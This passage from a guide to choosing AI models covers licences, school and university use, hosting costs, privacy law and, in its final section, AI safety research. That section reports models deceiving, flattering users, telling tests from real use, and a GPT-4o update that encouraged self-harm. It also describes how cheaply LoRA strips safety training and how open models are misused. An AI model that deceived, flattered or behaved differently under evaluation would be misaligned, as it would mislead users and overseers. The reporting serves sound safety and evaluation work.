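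The word "MIT" in a licence's name doesn't establish what the licence permits. Mistral released its programming model Devstral 2 in December 2025 under another "modified MIT" licence. The modification, which Willison quotes, removes all rights from anyone whose company or employer had more than $20 million in revenue in the preceding month. On a literal reading, that would exclude a researcher at a university that takes in $300 million a year, even if she only wanted to run the model on her laptop. Moonshot's condition on K2 would not have affected her. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

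### Publishing a fine-tuned model with a paper

Suppose a university researcher fine-tunes a model on librarians' past replies and wants to publish the fine-tuned model with her paper so that others can rerun her tests. She has the library's permission to use the replies. What she can publish depends on the model she started from.

With a GLM model under MIT, she can upload the complete tuned weights, or only the LoRA adapter, under any name. She has to include Z.ai's copyright notice and the MIT text. She can put her contribution under a different licence, though using MIT for everything would be simpler for readers. Before uploading, she should check whether the model was itself built from another one. For example, DeepSeek's distilled models are small models by other developers that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own model. Chae and colleagues point out that these models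 come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the original base model. If the base model was a Llama, she also has to meet Llama's conditions.

Llama-type terms allow her to publish her tuned model if she meets certain conditions. The Chinese developer MiniMax uses a licence worded much like Meta's. If she published a tuned MiniMax model under that licence, she would have to supply a copy of the agreement, add a notice file, and display "Built with MiniMax AI" somewhere such as the documentation or a related website. She would also have to start the model's name with "MiniMax", so "LibraryHelper" would become "MiniMax-LibraryHelper". She couldn't release the weights under Apache 2.0, because she has no right to drop MiniMax's conditions.

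With Kimi K3, she needs to include Moonshot's copyright and permission notice. She has no commercial product, so she needs neither a separate agreement nor the K3 label. But clause 2 also covers derivative works, so a large hosting company that wanted to sell access to her version would need its own agreement with Moonshot. If she labelled the model "MIT", she would mislead that company. She would probably publish only the adapter, since few readers could store another 1.56 terabytes. The licence doesn't mention adapters, but she can easily include the notice with one.

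If she tuned Gemini through Google's API, she has no weights to upload. She can publish the training examples, settings, test questions and outputs, and a reader can try to repeat the tuning for as long as Google offers that version, but the resulting model might answer differently. To run the paper's exact model, a colleague would need access through her account before Google retired it.

### How common each type of licence is

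Chae and colleagues also counted the licences of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The breakdown below is based on their totals.

| Licence | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 223 | 44.6% |
| MIT | 63 | 12.6% |
| Others that the team classed as permissive | 21 | 4.2% |
| Custom licence with use restrictions, such as Llama's | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
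| Others, such as modified MIT | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

About 61% of the 500 models had a permissive licence. That share may slightly overstate how free the models are, because 96 of them were Qwen models, to which Alibaba's separate policy may apply. Without the Qwen models, the permissive share would be about 52%.

Restricted licences are more common among the leading commercial models. They made up half of the downloadable models in RedMonk's sample, compared with 28% of the models with a stated licence here. People download a lot of small, older models, and developers have less reason to protect the income from those.

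The 75 models without an explicit licence are the hardest to use safely. Publishing a file doesn't by itself give others permission to copy it, so a careful institution would ask the developer for permission or choose another model.

### Whether copyright covers the weights

All of these licences rest on the assumption that the developer owns something it can license. For software, that is the copyright in the code. But copyright generally requires a human author, and a training program sets a model's weights automatically. Chae and colleagues write that there is no settled precedent but that weights are less likely than code to qualify for copyright. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" with no copyrightable work in it.

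Developers could still argue that choosing data and training methods involves human creativity. They might also have other rights, such as those under the EU's separate protection for databases or under a contract with anyone who clicked "accept" before downloading.

The doubt matters most for restrictions. If a court decided that Moonshot had no copyright in K3, users would lose little, because the licence was only giving them permission they didn't need. Moonshot could lose much more, because a hosting company might copy the weights from another site, sell access without an agreement, and argue that it had never accepted the licence. Few companies would want to be the first to test that argument in court. The library has no reason to, since it can meet the conditions of any licence discussed here by including a few text files.

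### Whether terms on outputs bind outsiders

Copyright is also a weak basis for stopping distillation, because a model's answers may have no human author either. According to RedMonk, this is why developers generally object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service.

Terms of service are a contract, and a contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it. Suppose a student collects 50,000 answers from a closed model and posts them online, and a company that has never had an account with the provider trains a competing model on them. The student may have broken the terms, but the company never agreed to them. The provider could try other claims, for example that the company knowingly encouraged the student to break the contract. Whether such a claim would succeed is unsettled and will probably vary between countries.

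The terms for the same model can depend on who runs it. K3's licence has no condition against training on outputs, so a laboratory that runs its own copy can use the answers to train a competing model. The data company Databricks forbids customers to use outputs from the Kimi models it offers to build anything that competes with those models, or to authorise anyone else to do so. A researcher who used Kimi through Databricks should therefore be careful about publishing its answers under a licence that lets anyone train on them. She could avoid the problem by running the model herself or using a host without that condition.

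### OpenMDW-1.1

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW to deal with several of these problems at once. It gives permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, and covers a release's weights, code, data and documentation. In *For Approval*, his submission of version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, Dolan (2026) says academics had found it complicated to choose a separate licence for each part of a release. OpenMDW requires people who pass on the material to keep the licence and existing notices with it, but places no conditions on outputs.

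The main dispute is over OpenMDW's rule on lawsuits. Anyone who sues claiming that the licensed material infringes a patent or copyright loses all their rights under the licence, unless they were sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar rule, but only for patents.

In the *For Approval* thread, Richard Fontana gave the example of a programmer who believes that a model has reproduced her code. If she sued the company distributing the model, she would lose permission to use the model and any code that came with it. Fontana wasn't sure whether she should lose it, but he could think of no approved licence that worked this way. Phipps (2026) had seen no example either. A defender of OpenMDW replied in the same thread that one approved licence, OCLC-2.0, ends a user's rights if the user brings any kind of intellectual property claim, but admitted not knowing that licence well.

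I think Fontana's objection is serious. Many programmers believe that AI companies trained models on their code without permission, and the clause discourages them from going to court, though it will never matter to most other users.

By early September, the Initiative had not decided whether to approve OpenMDW-1.1. Anyone whose purchasing rules require an approved licence can check the Initiative's current list. Approval also determines whether models under the licence count as Open Weights AI or only Weights Available AI in the G7 typology. Developers are already using OpenMDW licences. The OpenMDW project's *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under version 1.0 or 1.1 at the end of August, with Nvidia the best-known adopter. Approval would not change what those licences permit or make the models open source AI under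 the Initiative's definition, which depends on more than the licence.

### The EU's open source exemption

A developer's choice of licence also affects its duties under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 53, developers of open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. They still have to publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

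To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Models with "systemic risk" don't qualify, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained how it reads these conditions. A developer can't charge for access to the model. The licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, limits the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. It can require users to credit the developer and can include narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Only the EU's Court of Justice, not the Commission, can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

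On the Commission's reading, Kimi K3 fails the licence condition because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement, and Llama fails it because of its limit of 700 million users. K2 is a closer case, since its only condition is a form of credit, but whether that condition applies depends on a product's size. The Apertus policy, if it counts as part of the licence, would probably have to qualify as a set of proportionate safety restrictions. A GLM or DeepSeek model under MIT meets the licence condition, although the largest ones may exceed the computing threshold.

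The exemption doesn't require a developer to publish the training data, so gpt-oss-120b could qualify on its licence while Llama could not, even though neither comes with its data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against judging openness by licence alone because they worried about this kind of result.

The researcher with the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have any of these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A LoRA run on a few hundred library replies uses a tiny fraction of that.

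## Choosing a model for education research and teaching

No model is best on every feature, so a school or university has to decide which features matter most. A simple method is to set minimum requirements, drop every option that fails one, and rank the rest. Ranking first is risky, because a model that gives excellent answers could top the list even if the school can't lawfully send it pupils' work.

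Suppose a school wants a chatbot to help 13-year-olds with science homework. Pupils' messages must stay in the building or go only to a company under a suitable contract. The model must answer at least 90% of school science questions correctly, the same version must stay available for a whole school year, and the cost must not exceed $5,000 a year.

| Option | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat app with pupils' own accounts | Drop | The school has no contract with the company, which can change the model at any time. |
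| Closed model through the school's cloud supplier | Keep | The contract covers pupils' data, the version won't retire before the summer, and it passed the teachers' own test. |
| gpt-oss-20b on the school's machine | Keep | It scored 94% on a test of middle-school science, and the school controls the version. |
| Llama 3.1 8B on pupils' laptops | Drop | It scored 80% on the same test. |

The school can then rank the two remaining options by its next priority. If nobody can maintain a server, the school would probably choose the closed model. UC San Diego's *TritonGPT Large Language Models* similarly advises the university's staff to start from the task and the sensitivity of the data instead of a universal ranking.

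Requirements can differ between courses. Blankvoort describes one at Radboud University in which students rebuild a small language model to learn how it works. They need a well-documented model with published training code and data, but the exercise involves no student records, so it hardly matters where the model runs.

### Why control and predictable costs usually come first

Most education projects involve student records, and students often have little choice about taking part. A pupil whose teacher sets homework on a chatbot can't easily stop using it over its privacy terms, as an adult could. The school therefore has to know who will see the messages and how long they will keep them.

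Schools also tend to fix their budgets a year ahead, while students' use rises sharply before deadlines. If a school pays per token and caps its spending, its chatbot could stop working in exam week. AI agents make the bill harder to predict. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a project that uses agents to turn mathematics from books into computer-checked proofs. One 13-hour run through an API cost about $1,300.

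A school pays a fixed purchase price for its own machine, and overuse slows the machine down rather than increasing the bill. The school may still have to ration access. Ahmed, Deb and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* that two shared academic services in Germany and the Netherlands started limiting requests as more users ran agents.

Courses that run for years also risk losing a closed model from one year to the next. Qi (2026), in *NuPaD*, limits the disruption by keeping the teaching instructions separate from the model. Qi's physics tutor is a text file that students can load into ChatGPT, a model hosted by their university, or one on their own computer. The file instructs the model to question students before explaining. If they remain stuck, it should give a hint, then a similar worked problem, then a partial solution, and only then the full answer.

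If one model is retired, the teacher can load the same file into another, though the new model may follow the instructions less closely. Qi tried the tutor with several closed and open-weight models but has not yet measured whether students learn more from it.

### How privacy law affects the choice

Three laws matter most here, and none of them requires an open-weight model.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires schools and universities that receive federal education money to get consent before they disclose identifiable student records. One exception lets them share records with a contractor doing work their own staff would otherwise do, as long as they keep direct control over how the contractor uses the records. A university can therefore send student essays to a closed model under a contract that gives it this control, but the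 exception doesn't cover a lecturer who pastes them into a personal chat account.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent if they are aimed at children under 13 or their operators know they are collecting data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, allows a school to consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. A supplier that used pupils' chats to improve its other products would not meet that condition.

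The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a university to have a legal basis for using personal data, a contract with any company that processes the data for it, and safeguards if the data leaves the European Economic Area. These duties still apply when the university replaces names with codes, as long as it can match the codes to students. With some exceptions, the GDPR also stops institutions from leaving decisions with serious effects on a person, such as whether a student fails a degree, entirely to a machine. That rule applies wherever the model runs.

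In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked under FERPA with discussion posts from thousands of courses at an American public university, which they received only after all identifying information had been removed. They used the closed model GPT-4o-mini to sort 60,000 posts by type and the open-weight Llama 3 70B to answer 300 of the academic questions. They couldn't publish the posts, so other researchers can reuse the code but need their own data.

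Removing names protects students less well in personal essays, where a student might mention a parent's illness or a small town. Keeping the essays on the university's own server avoids sending them to an outside company, but the university still has to decide who inside it may read them. UC San Diego, which hosts models on campus, has four levels of data protection. According to *TritonGPT*, staff may use the university's chatbot with information up to the third level but not the most sensitive data.

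### Analysing students' words on a laptop

Education researchers often have a few dozen interviews or a few hundred survey answers, which a small model can process without a server. *Local LLMs for Text*, an online guide from data-edu, shows how to run gpt-oss-20b on a personal computer with LM Studio, a free program, so nothing leaves the machine. In the guide's example, the model finds themes in 99 universities' statements about AI, 15 at a time, and then combines the results.

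The model's final table gives "academic integrity" a count of 13 and a share of 25%, but 13 of 99 statements is 13%. The model seems to have divided by 52, the total for all six themes, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a quarter of the statements mention integrity. A closed model might have made the same mistake. Running a model locally protects the data but doesn't remove the need for someone to check the arithmetic.

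*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) warns that a researcher who uploads dozens of transcripts to a chat product may exceed the amount of text the model can consider at once. The product may then skip some interviews without the researcher noticing. The paper recommends using a program to send each transcript separately, which works with both open-weight and closed models.

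### What classroom studies have found

*Open-Source Large Language Models in Education* (2026) reviews research on models with downloadable weights and compares them with closed models on five axes: licensing, transparency, adaptability, deployment control and cost structure. These axes largely match the features in a model's profile, with adaptability meaning mainly fine-tuning. Google lets customers fine-tune Gemini, so the review is too pessimistic when it describes closed models as allowing changes only to the prompt.

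The reviewers found about 441 records and kept ten studies. Most took place in university computing courses, and only two in secondary school physics classes. The models gave feedback, tutored students or helped teachers prepare and mark work.

Four of the ten studies reported students' opinions, which were mostly positive. Students felt more motivated and confident, and they liked having help at any hour. Only one study, of a course on programming for digital maps, measured learning with a test and analysed the results statistically. Students did worse on a short quiz about interpreting code after chatbots became available, even after the researcher allowed for their earlier programming experience. Another study planned tests before and after the teaching but reported no results from the second test.

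One bad quiz result doesn't show that chatbots harm learning. The review describes the finding as a correlation in one place and as the result of a controlled experiment in another, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. Still, one plausible explanation is that students who get working code from a chatbot have less reason to read it line by line, which is the skill the quiz tested. A teacher could respond by asking students to explain the code before they submit it.

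The review found no consistent difference in how students experienced open-weight and proprietary models. A school that chooses an open-weight model should therefore do so for control, privacy or cost, without expecting better learning.

Several of the studies gave control or reproducibility as a reason for using an open model, but they often didn't report how they fixed the model version, what they logged, or when a person had to review an answer. The reviewers propose that future studies report these details, along with when students may use the model and who makes the final decision about its output. Without this information, another school couldn't reproduce how the model was used in teaching, even if it copied the software.

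Full logs of prompts and answers help a teacher find mistakes, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that logs linking conversations to named students create extra privacy duties under the GDPR. Nebula, a service at VU Amsterdam, records the number of tokens and active users without storing conversations. A researcher who needs the full text could collect it from a small group of students who agree, and set a date for deleting it.

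### Nine open-weight models on school science

The most useful evidence for the science homework chatbot comes from *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open-weight models on 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions. The questions were based on the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American states use. About a third asked for facts, and the rest tested understanding or its application.

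| Model | Parameters | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 93% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 98% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 97% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 92% | 96% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 91% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 94% | 96% |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 billion | 83% | 81% |
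| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 80% | 78% |

These are first-attempt scores. The two smallest models did worst, but among the rest, newer models often beat larger, older ones. A school could run gpt-oss-20b on the $2,000 graphics card considered for the library and get slightly better results than with Llama 3.3, which is more than three times as large.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, and a panel of three other models checked them. A team member who had taught school science for ten years then reviewed 240 of them. She found that 236 matched the intended standard and that none had a wrong reference answer. The other four covered related topics but missed the standard's main point, such as a question about wave frequency for a standard about wave energy.

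Some of the models' scores are probably too high. The top-scoring model, gpt-oss-120b, helped select the test questions, because it was on the panel and the team dropped questions on which the panel disagreed. Another Nemotron model marked all the answers, including Nemotron 3 Nano's. Many questions were also so easy that almost every model got them right, which makes small gaps at the top of the table unreliable. The gap between the 8-billion-parameter models and the others is large enough to take seriously.

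The test measures scientific knowledge, which is only part of tutoring. The reviewed questions included no diagrams or data to interpret, and no model had to work out why a pupil was confused. The team didn't test closed models on the same questions or check how well any model would protect children from harmful answers.

### Open and closed models marking the same work

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared closed and open-weight models at scoring student writing. In a computer science course at the Technical University of Darmstadt, students wrote research proposals and reviewed each other's drafts. Three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and four open-weight ones (two sizes of gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 80B) scored 55 of the drafts on 31 criteria and 110 student reviews on 22 criteria. The researchers measured how closely each model's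 scores matched the instructors'.

Overall, the closed models came closer, but the detailed results are more mixed than the claim in the paper's summary that they "consistently outperform" the open-weight models. GPT-5.2 was the best model at scoring proposals and one of the worst at scoring reviews, while Llama 3.3 did the opposite. All seven models performed fairly similarly on the reviews.

In one draft, a student described broad goals without stating a research question. One instructor scored the research question 0 out of 2 and another scored it 1. GPT-5.2 gave it 0 and Claude gave it 1, but Llama 3.3 gave it full marks, with feedback that the question was clearly formulated. A student who relied on Llama's feedback would not have known what to fix.

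The instructors also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.20 for proposals and 0.13 for reviews, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though this measure can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gets the same mark. Because of this disagreement, Zyska and colleagues compared the models with the spread of human scores instead of a single correct mark. They recommend using the models to support instructors, with a person still responsible for grades.

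Other marking studies are more favourable to open-weight models. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) found that Ministral-3 8B scored several qualities of argumentative essays about as well as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and sometimes better. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gayed, in which fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B matched or beat proprietary models. That study tested only 360 essays on two topics.

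Closed models seem to have a small advantage when they haven't been adapted to the task, but a different task or some fine-tuning can cancel it. All these studies measure agreement with human markers, so they don't show which model's feedback would most improve a student's next essay.

### What universities pay to host a model

UC San Diego runs TritonGPT, one of the largest campus AI services, on machines at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. According to Government Technology's *Meet TritonGPT*, it grew in six months from 400 test users to 37,000 faculty, staff and student employees. EDUCAUSE Review's *Ushering in a New Era of AI-Driven Data Insights* describes plans to extend it to about 40,000 students. The university's developers told Ithaka S+R, in *How Can Universities Create AI Tools for their Communities?*, that they pay no licence or token charges for the model but spend more on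 hardware at the start.

Government Technology compares the service with commercial products at $30 per user per month, which would come to $13.3 million a year for 37,000 people, but few universities of this size would pay the list price. Babson Generator's *The three providers* reports that California State University committed $17 million to OpenAI over 18 months, or roughly $25 per student per year for about 460,000 students. At that rate, 37,000 accounts would cost about $0.9 million a year. Hosting therefore saves far less than it would at the list price, and the saving still has to cover machines, electricity and staff.

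A university can also save money by paying for use instead of buying everyone an account. Boise State University, which has 30,000 students, would have paid more than $7 million a year for individual licences. AWS, which supplies the computing, says the university's own platform cut the cost per user by 80%. Such a saving doesn't require open-weight models, because it can come from not paying for accounts that many people hardly use.

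A smaller service can run on modest hardware. Ahmed and colleagues report that Nebula runs on two graphics cards and has handled up to about 35 people at once, while a similar service at Delft University of Technology uses three cards. Staff can cost much more than the cards. Blablador, a German academic service, began largely as one person's work and now has a team of four. At $50 an hour and 1,700 hours a year each, four people would cost $340,000 a year.

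Smaller institutions may be able to use open-weight models hosted by someone else. According to UW–Madison, the National Research Platform, a publicly supported American network, runs open-weight models that researchers and educators at eligible institutions can use for free. A school should also check which model a campus chatbot uses and where it runs. The university chatbot described in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which had 5,593 users by the end of the study, used GPT-4o by default, running in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden. The university controlled only the software around the models.

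### Scoring essays and answering questions

Two calculations show when price should affect the choice. In the first, a researcher wants to score 40,000 essays once. Each request contains 1,500 tokens of essay and instructions, and each answer has 300 tokens, for a total of 60 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. At GPT-5's 2025 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $75 and the output costs $120, for a total of $195.

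The second is for a course assistant that answers a million questions a year, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The 3 billion input tokens cost $3,750 and the 500 million output tokens cost $5,000, for a total of $8,750 a year.

The table adds prices from October 2026. The last column applies the break-even formula from the cost section to the $30,000 pair of A100 cards that can run gpt-oss-120b. The calculation allows $1,050 a year for round-the-clock electricity and $2,400 a year for four hours of a technician's time each month.

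| Closed model | 40,000 essays | A million questions a year | Years for the cards to pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | $195 | $8,750 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | $240 | $11,000 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | $480 | $22,000 | 1.6 |

Scoring the essays with even the most expensive model costs less than checking its work, since researchers would need 83 hours to mark 1,000 essays at five minutes each. They should therefore choose a model based on privacy and quality. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) points out that large public-school classes might benefit most from automated feedback but often can't send pupils' writing to an outside company. A researcher with the same restriction could score all 40,000 essays on the two A100s in about 91 hours.

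Prompt design can affect the bill more than the choice of model does. Zyska and colleagues got scores closer to the instructors' when they asked about all the criteria in one prompt. Asking about 31 criteria separately would require sending each essay 31 times, raising GPT-5's input bill from $75 to $2,325.

The course assistant costs enough to make it worth calculating the cost of hosting. At the speed Pan and colleagues assume, the two cards could process the year's tokens in about 4,400 hours, or half a year. But they would probably be too slow the night before a deadline, when hundreds of students might ask questions at once. The comparison also depends on gpt-oss-120b being good enough, which the university would have to test on its own course.

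Renting a card all year would be more expensive. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists September prices for one H100, a faster data-centre card, of about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist companies and $7 to $11 from the largest clouds. Even at $2 an hour, a year of rental costs about $17,500, which is more than the cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol.

Paying a hosting company per token for a smaller open-weight model may be the cheapest option. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* reports that, in two trial runs for the mathematics project, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $4.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $26.68. DeepSeek took about two and a half times as long. If the same price ratio held for the course assistant, its annual bill would fall from $11,000 to about $1,750. The university would still need a contract with the host that covers student data.

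A million questions is a lot for one course. Ahmed and colleagues describe a ten-week engineering course with 300 students. If each student asked 20 questions a week, the total of 60,000 questions would cost $660 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The school with the science chatbot could also afford the closed model. If 500 pupils asked ten questions a week for 36 weeks, the school would pay about $2,000, which is below its $5,000 limit.

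For a whole university, the yearly cost of using a commercial model could be enough to pay for a small hosting team. One Dutch institution counted about 3.5 million requests a month from its network to commercial AI providers. If each were the size of a course question, they would cost about $460,000 a year at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices.

### When a closed model is the better choice

A closed model is often the sensible choice for a school without technical staff. A teacher can start using it the same week, and the supplier repairs the servers.

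The need for filters for young users may be an even stronger reason to use a large supplier. A pupil using a homework chatbot might mention self-harm or try to get it to write something cruel about a classmate. A large supplier can employ people to look for cases the filters handle badly and update them, while a school that runs its own model has to do that work itself. A school that uses a supplier should still test the filters with realistic messages, since a product designed for adults may handle a child's question badly.

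Filters can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found with its attack log. Someone analysing interviews about bullying might need a model that doesn't refuse to summarise the worst parts.

Contracts can address many privacy concerns. According to UC San Diego's *Build on the models the campus already approved*, the university's agreements for closed cloud models prohibit training on its data. The university approves its gateway, which offers both cloud and campus-hosted models, for the same three levels of data as TritonGPT. However, Ahmed and colleagues report that negotiating and monitoring such contracts takes privacy officers a lot of time, especially when every new tool needs its own review.

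A university can also offer both kinds of model through one service. Nebula gives users a single access key for its local models and for closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A lecturer could use a closed model to draft exercises from published lecture notes, and a local one to summarise what students wrote about their mental health. The lecturer needs rules on which data each model may receive, but Ahmed and colleagues found that such rules were missing or unclear at many Dutch institutions.

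## Choosing a model for AI safety research and judging a release

AI safety researchers use models to study how AI could cause harm. Developers and governments also consult them about which models are safe to publish, so researchers sometimes have a say in whether a developer publishes a model's weights, unlike a university choosing a chatbot for its students.

### Two projects with opposite requirements

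Safety researchers can choose a model by dropping every option that fails a minimum requirement and ranking the rest. The best choice depends heavily on the project.

To study what happens inside a model when it flatters a user instead of correcting a mistake, a research team has to read and change the model's activations. It also wants a version that nobody can withdraw. A team testing whether the most capable AI could help an untrained person do something dangerous needs a leading model, preferably before release. It needs a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do.

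| Option | Studying flattery inside a model | Testing the most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 through the public API | Drop: no activations | Partly useful: shows how the product behaves, but refusals and filters may hide its abilities |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with special access | Keep only if Anthropic agrees to show activations | Keep, if Anthropic agrees |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Keep only with a very large machine | Drop: about three months behind |
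| gpt-oss-120b | Keep | Drop: a 2025 model |
| Olmo 3 | Keep; rank first if the team also wants to search the training data | Drop: a 2025 model |

The flattery team can start work this afternoon. The other team has to negotiate with Anthropic.

Anthropic keeps its own weights private but has done some of its safety research on other developers' open models. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Small models suit this work because each experiment takes little compute, so an agent can try many methods and keep the ones that improve the score.

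It's unclear how far the results carry over to frontier models. Size can change a model's behaviour a lot. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training on insecure code reliably affected only the two largest open-weight models. Frontier models may also be harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a method could lower a frontier model's deception score without making it more honest outside the test. And the agents worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure, which may not include the most worrying ones.

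Researchers could check some of this by trying the best methods on larger and larger open-weight models. If the benefit held from 8 billion parameters to several hundred billion, they would have reason to expect it in a frontier model. If it shrank at each step, it might not carry over. Outsiders would again need the developer's help to test the methods on a closed frontier model.

### What outside evaluators of closed models receive

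Developers of closed models let some outsiders test them before release. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that these evaluators usually had little time and got black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning text. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

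In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try known ways around the safeguards. They rarely have time to design a new test for the model, or to fix and rerun one that failed for a minor technical reason. The main danger is that they miss an ability the model has. A short evaluation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because nobody has time to check a surprising result.

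Evaluators ask for deeper access to the model, more time and more information. Charnock and colleagues describe several levels of disclosure, and the table gives examples from the lowest and highest.

| Subject | Least disclosure | Most disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which topics the developer left out | A detailed breakdown, with supervised searches of the data |
| Deployment | The system prompt and the model's tools | The design of the software around the model |
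| The developer's own tests | A statement about whether the results conflict with the evaluator's | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list | Direct access to the filters and the safety training data |

OpenAI once told the research organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is of some use, but it doesn't show METR how OpenAI ran its tests.

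Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may end up testing a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who handles all the evaluators' requests.

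In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors to examine whole companies as well as models. The auditors would interview staff, read records of safety decisions and check how the company uses its models internally. Public documents can't replace this, they argue, because readers can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. At the next level, which is their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes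 enough to undermine them.

Researchers don't need permission to test an open-weight model after its release, and they have no deadline, but legal risk can still deter them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that some major open-weight developers have terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith tests of their safeguards. If tests reveal a serious danger, the developer can no longer recall the model.

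### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Casper and colleagues give an example of a closed developer correcting a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b later reached more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

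Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved earlier.

Publishing weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Anyone who runs the model can leave out the filters around it, and removing the refusals trained into the weights takes only a little more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a study that undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but the provider of a closed model can notice this and close the account.

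People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless examples made a model less safe. If the library fine-tunes Apertus on 500 polite replies about overdue books, it should test again whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

The developer also can't see how people use downloaded copies of the model, so it may never learn that someone is misusing them. A company that offers its model through an API can look for suspicious requests, limit them and ban customers.

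### Evidence of misuse

The clearest evidence of harm concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have made thousands of fine-tuned versions of language models with safeguards disabled, and have adapted some specifically for malicious tasks.

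The number of such models is weak evidence of the number of attacks, because some people want a model without refusals for legitimate work, as Hugging Face did when it analysed its attack log. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) reported that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

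On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

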